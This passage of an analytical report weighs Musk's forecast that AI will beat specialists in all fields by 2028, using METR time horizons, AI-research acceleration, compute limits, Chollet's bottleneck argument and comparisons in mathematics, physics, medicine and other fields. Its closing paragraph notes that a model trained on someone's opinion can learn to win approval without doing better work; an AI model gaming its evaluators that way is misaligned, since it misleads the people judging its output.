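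### His forecasts for Grok

Musk's forecasts about his own AI models are more relevant here than his forecasts about cars. They are also easier to check than his 2028 forecast, because testing firms regularly compare models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he predicted in March 2026 that xAI would catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within the year and then outpace them. In July he told The Economist that Anthropic's Fable was "still clearly the smartest model".

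On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which was not yet out, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. International Business Times UK reported the remarks in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The new date falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027, so even if he is right, xAI will have missed the earlier date of the end of 2026. Anthropic may also have a better model by then, in which case passing Opus 5.5 would not mean that xAI had caught up.

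The claim is also much smaller than his earlier one for the same model. Musk had once said that Grok 5 would be AGI or indistinguishable from it, but he now expected it to overtake a model that a competitor was already selling. He was frank about Grok's current weakness, but he again predicted success within a few months.

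## The argument from the pace of AI progress

Musk gave no reasons in the September reply, so any argument for it has to be a reconstruction. The best starting point is his April 2024 claim that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, with software breakthroughs to come as well. With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. AI's measured ability is growing exponentially.
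2. The growth will last until 2028.
3. The measured tasks stand for the work of all fields.
4. An AI that does a field's tasks better than its specialists has beaten the field.

Musk has never set out the argument like this, and he may have had other reasons for his forecast. His 2024 remarks were mostly about what goes into AI, such as chips, but the argument depends on a measure of what AI can do. The most influential such measure is METR's time horizon.

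### Time horizons

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which shows how the AI's chance of success changes with the time people need. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

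In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

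The end of 2027 is about 13 months after that update, and the end of 2028 about 25 months. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach

27 × 2^(13 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 330 hours by the end of 2027, and

27 × 2^(25 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3,300 hours by the end of 2028.

The first figure is about eight weeks of full-time work, and the second is more than a year and a half. An AI with the longer horizon would have about a 50% chance of completing a well-specified software project that would take a skilled person that long.

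The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives about seven months for the period since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would be about 98 hours at the end of 2027 and 320 hours at the end of 2028, so AI would reach the eight-week mark a year later.

### How reliable the trend is

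The current horizon is less certain than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that size matters little for Musk's dates, because the horizon currently grows by that much in a little over four months. The statistical uncertainty can be larger. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model, and the difference between those two figures equals more than a year of progress at the current pace.

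Equal multiples of task length also do not always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed the easy stretch by early 2025, so it exaggerates progress in the older part of the trend more than in the recent part.

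A 50% success rate also leaves out reliability. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, and one failure ruins the whole project. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of success is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Repeated attempts can help when a test shows which ones failed, but less than the 50% figure suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

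In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody knows how the curves look at 95% or 99%. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It expects similar growth at higher success rates but has not measured 99%, because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If METR is right, a stricter standard delays when AI reaches a given task length but does not stop progress towards it. The delay could easily push that date past Musk's 2028 deadline.

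### Performance on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that software scores them, that none involves other people or AI agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives success rates for OpenAI's coding agents on its own researchers' work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore only a little over two hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

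A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so a tenfold shortfall would put AI's horizon on real work only about a year behind its horizon on METR's tasks, if both improved equally fast. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their horizon must have more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier tasks.

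Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more pessimistic because he looks at the horizon for 80% success. He puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work and 9 minutes for Google's, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's tasks would suggest, and he finds that the gap is widening. Part of the gap comes from how people estimate the hours a task takes. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that they may need up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it well. But this difference in familiarity would not explain why the gap is widening, so the widening is stronger evidence than the gap's size that progress on tidy tasks carries over only partly to real ones.

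### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could continue, or even accelerate, if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. The most discussed evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI's help with research could explain about 80% of the acceleration.

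Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There are also other explanations. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's rise was catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

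The change looks smaller at OpenAI. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of a broad capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in an outside estimate that starts in late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people, though one specialist credited an AI agent with suggesting important ones.

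Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited its unusually strong Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

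The October statement deserves more weight because it refers to measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's remark gave no figures. But both could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a lot of useful research just to keep progress at its old speed.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can direct research, not only carry it out. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so differences in coding skill had little effect. They then compared how much computing each model and the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score.

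Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, however, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If these trends continued for 25 months, efficiency would rise more than 300-fold but final scores only about threefold. Whether AI research is about to take off therefore depends partly on whether progress comes mainly from reaching the same results sooner or from reaching better ones.

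None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invention, meaning a component absent from the existing literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark supplied the problems, nearly always with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, efficiency roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also doesn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving.

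Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, just before Musk's final deadline. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the skills they didn't measure improve as quickly as the ones they measured.

### Power, chips and money

Musk's figure for hardware growth was much too high. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months, whereas Musk had said it takes a year at most. This may partly explain why his predicted dates have slipped since 2024.

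Musk could be right about the pace of AI progress even if he is wrong about the hardware. METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year while hardware grew far more slowly, so better software, better training and heavier use of the available chips must have contributed a lot.

Electricity may become a tighter limit. The shortfall of about 15 gigawatts that Musk predicted for 2027 is roughly the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors. If the current trend holds through 2027 and a shortage then halves the rate of progress for all of 2028, the horizon would reach about 1,000 hours by the end of that year instead of 3,300. That is still about six months of full-time work, so even a serious shortage would not necessarily keep AI from taking on long projects.

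The cost of using AI is also rising quickly. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that growth continued for another year, the figure would reach nearly $800,000 a day. Either the price of a given amount of AI work will fall very quickly, or growth in its use will slow well before then. The largest technology companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in data centres, and another tenfold increase would bring that to several trillion a year.

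### Chollet's bottleneck argument

Chollet has a more general reason to doubt that the growth will last. In November 2017, he argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that self-improving systems tend to progress in a straight line or an S-shaped curve, because improving one part turns another into a bottleneck. He developed the argument in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

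Chollet's main example is science, which improves itself by producing better computers and instruments. The number of scientists and the computing power available to them have grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of past discoveries. If progress were exponential, significant discoveries should have become more frequent or more important, but Chollet said the graph of the ratings was flat in physics, biology and medicine.

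He attributed this to "exponential friction". The first people to enter a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive experiments to run. Chollet compared this to a device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. It would not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would limit it, and without air something else would. The shortages Musk described in 2024, from chips to transformers to electricity, fit the same pattern.

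Chollet told Fridman that his argument was an intuition, not a proof, and some of the friction he describes comes from human limits. A new scientist needs years to learn a field, while every copy of an AI model starts with the same knowledge. AI would still need costly experiments, though, and AI research itself depends on them.

Chollet also suggested that scientists keep progress linear by investing more as discoveries become harder. If so, the linear trend partly reflects how much people have chosen to spend, and a sudden supply of cheap AI systems that can do research could push progress above it.

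METR's findings at Anthropic are newer evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that a shortage of computing power for experiments already strictly limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that research there roughly doubled in speed although the growth of computing power had not accelerated. Under a strict limit, extra AI labour should have made little difference. Davidson still thinks such a limit could appear later.

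Chollet's argument may also be compatible with METR's exponential trend. The horizon grows exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so whether growth is "exponential" depends on the measure. Exponentially growing resources that produce one doubling every few months could be what Chollet described.

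This weakens Chollet's argument as an objection to Musk, whose forecast requires only that AI pass the best specialists by the end of 2028, not that its ability grow exponentially on every scale. Steady progress could be enough if the remaining gap is small. Science could also remain slow after that, since an AI might plan chemistry experiments better than any chemist while the experiments took as long as ever. Chollet accepted in the same interview that exponential improvement was probably possible "to some extent" within a specific area.

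Chollet's September 2026 comment doesn't show whether he still holds this view. He neither repeated nor withdrew the bottleneck argument, and his forecast about science is consistent with it, since fields can come to depend on computing without advancing faster.

### From measured tasks to all fields

Even if the growth lasts until 2028, it is weak evidence about all fields unless the measured tasks resemble the work in those fields. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI could automate every job. METR's tasks come mainly from software, have clear goals and require little knowledge of a particular workplace. It found similar exponential trends in other areas, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

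In a field where AI's time horizon is now a hundredth of METR's figure, or about 16 minutes, the same growth would bring it to only about 33 hours by the end of 2028. Growth in such a field may also be slower. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends on judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

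Even an AI that can complete a field's tasks may not beat its specialists. METR measures whether an AI's work meets a set standard, not whether it is better than the best person's, and a longer horizon does not mean better work on short tasks. An AI that could finish a 3,300-hour software project might still be less accurate than a doctor at a diagnosis that takes the doctor ten minutes. The work of a field also includes deciding which problems matter and what counts as a good answer, and an AI could excel at every task it was set without being able to do either.

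## How AI compares with specialists in different fields

By December 2026, AI had proved mathematical conjectures that no mathematician had been able to prove, and it could do calculations it was given in theoretical physics about as well as the best physicists. In simulations, it diagnosed illnesses better than general doctors. It had not outperformed people across the whole of any field, and in surgery, fieldwork and the skilled trades it was at most a tool. Its lead is largest where someone can quickly check whether an answer is right.

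The table gives the strongest of the four readings of "beat" that AI met for each kind of work. None met full replacement.

| Work | How people check it | Strongest reading met |
|---|---|---|
| Proving stated conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science | proof checker | better than the best specialist |
| Set calculations in theoretical physics | comparison with a known answer | better than the typical specialist, and roughly level with the best |
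| Whole research projects in physics | known numbers and expert judgement | indispensable tool, or close to it |
| Diagnosis | comparison with the confirmed diagnosis | better than the typical practitioner, in simulation |
| Discovery in biology | laboratory experiments | indispensable tool |
| Deciphering old texts | whether the result is readable | better than the typical specialist |
| Interpreting archaeological sites | later excavations, if any | indispensable tool at most |
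| Short office tasks, including legal ones | blind grading by professionals | better than the typical specialist, or close to it |
| Literature | readers' opinions | disputed |
| Surgery, fieldwork and skilled trades | inspection, or the patient's recovery | indispensable tool at most |

### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis is about a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros that matter here lie on one straight line. The proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

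The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later because experts had vetted Lean's standard statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the logic. A checker could contain a bug, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

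Mathematicians can be sure that the proof is correct without yet understanding it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Explaining why a theorem is true is part of a mathematician's job, and AI hasn't yet finished explaining this one. It may soon, since a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared within five days.

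AI is well ahead of mathematicians at finding proofs. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time, and in October it released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Five years earlier, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

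If a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo holds up, a specialist working without AI has matched the greatest of these results, the proof of the general Riemann hypothesis, though far more slowly. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released the 900-page draft hours after Alpöge's announcement. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that Masullo had worked on it for 12 years and that Vakil had planned another year of editing and review.

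Yam News reported that four of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, were still at least partly open in late November. They are P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. These open problems are weak evidence of whether AI is better than the best mathematicians, because no mathematician has solved them either.

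A bigger problem for the comparison is that the companies choose which results to announce. When OpenAI published ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems "without success" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try, and they don't announce those failures either. Still, no mathematician has produced hundreds of significant results in a few months, so even a high rate of unannounced failures would leave AI ahead.

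### AI alone and AI guided by a specialist

These results don't all show what AI can do alone. At one extreme, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a ChatGPT subscription to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the proof used a method no human had thought of. Price could hardly have steered the model towards it, so the mathematics must have come almost entirely from the AI.

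The Riemann proof is closer to the other extreme. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. In a note quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he says he steered himself and Claude toward combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy setting". He then found the right analogous situation for the full problem, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him.

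Claude had tried the same problem with much less help that summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member simply told an unreleased version of the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By November the model may have improved, and it also had Alpöge's help. Nobody has separated the two effects, so the proof shows that a specialist with AI can outperform every specialist without it, but not that the specialist was unnecessary.

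Navier–Stokes is an intermediate case. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours, but Awan stresses the earlier human research in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were pursuing a rival proof based on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

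People have also improved on AI's results and developed methods it relies on. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, and within weeks mathematicians substantially improved on its result, according to Quanta Magazine. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Claude took days to beat a record that mathematicians had spent years trying to beat, in the search for elliptic curves of high "rank", a measure of how many independent rational solutions an equation has. The AI-assisted searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

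Under this report's reading of the forecast, AI has to beat specialists who work without it, and it has done so at proving stated conjectures. A stricter test would be whether specialists can still add anything to what AI does alone. In mathematics they still could in November 2026, at least on the hardest problem.

### Theoretical computer science

OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which researchers had been trying to settle since 2002. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution takes too long to find, so programs compute an approximate one instead. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least about 88% of the maximum number of links between the groups. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving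 the problem exactly.

According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is evidence that AI does more than search faster through known methods. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, so people can check it as they checked Alpöge's.

Specialists have also seen AI overtake their own work. In August an OpenAI model proved that if two players who share quantum entanglement can't always win a cooperative game, their chance of winning many copies of it at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on the question as a graduate student and calls what he produced some of his "proudest work". Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*,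 lists the question among ten problems that the company's model solved in a single batch. As in mathematics, AI is therefore better than the best specialists here in the sense that it proves what they could not, although they had posed the problems.

### Physics

Two teams tested some of the same models on physics in the autumn of 2026 and got very different results. One team gave the models set calculations, and the other gave them whole research projects.

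*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in eleven areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. A physicist who had co-written the original paper needed about a day, and other experts would have needed several. Two of the weaker models simply reused the five-dimensional formulas.

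OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without internet access, each solved 46. The team ran each model only once, and with 50 problems a score of 98% is consistent with a true rate as low as about 90%. The team also first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors. The test shows that AI covers many more specialisms than any one physicist, but no physicists took it under the same conditions, so it can't show exactly how AI compares with the best of them.

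The problems were deliberately routine. Chandra and colleagues told contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them, and most problems extended a known calculation. The team also had the impression, which it could not quantify, that current agents choose uninteresting problems on their own and are poor at switching to an easier question when the original proves too hard.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured some of what TheoPhysEval left out. Forty-two physicists turned 56 of their own research projects into tasks, each with a short brief like one a supervisor might give. An AI agent had ten hours to search the literature, choose a method, carry out the work and write a paper. To pass, the agent had to get the numbers right, and another AI system had to find that the paper met every requirement the physicist considered essential.

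Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27.4%), while GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but about two in five of those papers still failed on an essential requirement.

Long projects give small errors more chances to add up, which could in principle explain Astra's fall from 98% to 23%. If a project consisted of 72 calculations, each with a 98% chance of success, the chance of getting them all right would be

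0.98⁷² ≈ 0.23

But when physicists read Astra's failed attempts, they rarely found a wrong calculation or a gap in its knowledge. In 48% of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough. For example, the agent might test a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. In 34%, the agent lacked an expert's sense of what mattered, such as the main source of error in an experiment.

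The comparison is in some ways unfair to AI. The physicists had spent more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, an average of over 140 hours each, and they wrote the requirements with their own finished work in mind. Nobody asked other physicists to do the same tasks in ten hours, and most would surely have failed. AI could still be better at research than the typical physicist, but the result shows that it can't yet reliably do what specialists do on their own subjects.

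### Medicine and biology

Diagnosis is easier to check than most medical work because researchers can use old cases in which the illness is known. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

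General physicians are a fair standard for ordinary emergencies, so AI was better than the typical practitioner at that task. They are a weaker standard for hard cases, which a hospital would normally refer to a specialist in the relevant disease. AI also received information that had already been collected and written down. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and someone has to notice the swelling or feel the lump before it can be recorded. The comparison also didn't cover treatment, which takes up much of a doctor's time.

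In biology, the autumn's most prominent claim is disputed. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the company's biologists can't read them.

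Even if Anthropic's account is right, the discovery is weaker evidence that AI can beat specialists than the proofs in mathematics are. If Mestre is right about the overlap, specialists had made the same discovery, so AI at best matched them. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out requires laboratory work. For now, AI in biology is closer to an indispensable tool, as AlphaFold already was.

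### Old texts and archaeology

A cipher solution is easy to check because a wrong key nearly always produces nonsense. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, work that could have taken weeks by hand, according to TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence*. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, verified the result. He told AFP in October that AI had helped people solve most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

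Claude solved a more recent historical puzzle in under half an hour. For over 25 years, cryptographers had wondered how the US National Security Agency chose the starting values for some widely used encryption curves. The popular theory was that the values came from a passphrase containing a joke. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that Claude, without being told that theory, traced them to an ordinary random-number generator started with timestamps from 1997 and 1998. The method reproduced every digit of the values, which rules out coincidence. One related value remains unexplained.

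Restorations of damaged inscriptions are harder to check, but researchers can set a test by hiding letters they already know. In Google DeepMind's 2022 test on Greek inscriptions, its program Ithaca restored 62% of the hidden text correctly. Historians restored 25% alone and 72% with Ithaca's help. So AI passed the typical specialist at this task years ago, though specialists using it did better still. The test didn't cover interpreting a site, which has no known answer to check against.

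### Office work, law and literature

Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would still struggle to plan a wedding, because their ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Tests of AI on paid work in late 2025 had mixed results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compared AI's work with another professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5%.

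Both results predate the models of 2026, so the 2.5% in particular is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The gap between the two results is more informative, because GDPval supplied the files and a clear request, while the freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often combined several kinds of work. FrontierPhysics found a similar gap a year later with much stronger models.

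A lawyer can judge a contract clause quickly, but it may take years in court to learn whether a litigation strategy was good, and even then the better argument can lose. AI's good results on short legal tasks therefore don't show that it is better than the typical lawyer at legal work as a whole.

Literature has no correct answer, so comparisons between AI and human writers depend on readers' judgment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked only from instructions. That preference reversed when the researchers trained a model on the author's complete works. This is good evidence about short imitations, but Marcus's complaint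 is that no AI can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, which also needs a plot, a subject and a voice of its own.

### Robots and work done by hand

Rodney Brooks's estimate, which Marcus quoted in September, is that no humanoid robot in use is even 1% as productive as a person. Brooks gave no measurement with it, and for some narrow jobs it is probably much too low. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory. That is

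90,000 ÷ 1,250 = 72

parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. A person could certainly work faster, but not a hundred times faster.

The figure comes from the company itself and covers one repetitive job in a place designed for it. A factory worker can also clear a jam, train a newcomer and move to another station the same day. Brooks's estimate is more plausible for that whole range of work. That range matters for electricians and archaeologists because each wall or trench they work on is different.

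AI has had a similarly narrow success in surgery. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot clip and cut the duct and artery that surgeons must sever to remove a gallbladder. It succeeded without human help on all eight pig gallbladders they tried, though it was slower than a surgeon. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. A robot that does one stage of one operation in those conditions is a long way from beating the typical surgeon.

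In laboratory work, planning an experiment and analysing its results are much closer to what AI does well than aligning a laser or keeping cells alive. Software already controls some instruments, and a paper by You and colleagues cites AI systems that work with them. But the agents in FrontierPhysics worked entirely on computers, even on the experimental projects, where the physicists supplied any data the agents needed.

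### Slow experiments

AI may progress more slowly in some fields because their experiments take years. A cancer trial that enrols its last patient today and measures five-year survival can't produce its results before December 2031, three years after Musk's final deadline. In that time, AI developers can run millions of software tests and train their models on the results.

In fields where experiments are slow, Musk's forecast could come true well before anyone can confirm it. Slow experiments delay human specialists as much as AI, so they don't prevent AI from being the better scientist. By 2028, for example, an AI could choose more promising drugs than any pharmacologist. Researchers could compare the two within months by asking them to predict the results of trials that are about to finish, but this tests judgement about existing experiments more than the ability to design new ones.

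### Scarce data

Models learn from examples, and some fields have few. This was a stronger argument against the forecast at the start of 2026, when AI was very bad at learning from a few attempts. The best evidence that it has improved comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

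Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often identified what a single action did but misinterpreted how the game worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

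In a run of the second kind, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Astra was compared with members of the public, not specialists, so the result doesn't meet any of the four readings for a field. The games are small and follow fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. But the result weakens the claim that AI needs vast amounts of data about each new problem.

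A shortage of data is still an obstacle for AI in practical work. Surgeons and bricklayers learn partly by touch, and few people have recorded what their hands feel. Where the evidence no longer exists, as with an archaeological layer that a builder destroyed, the loss limits AI and people equally.

### No agreed standard of success

No software can check an answer in literature or the interpretation of history, so a developer has to train the model on somebody's opinion. The model can then learn to get that person's approval without doing better work.

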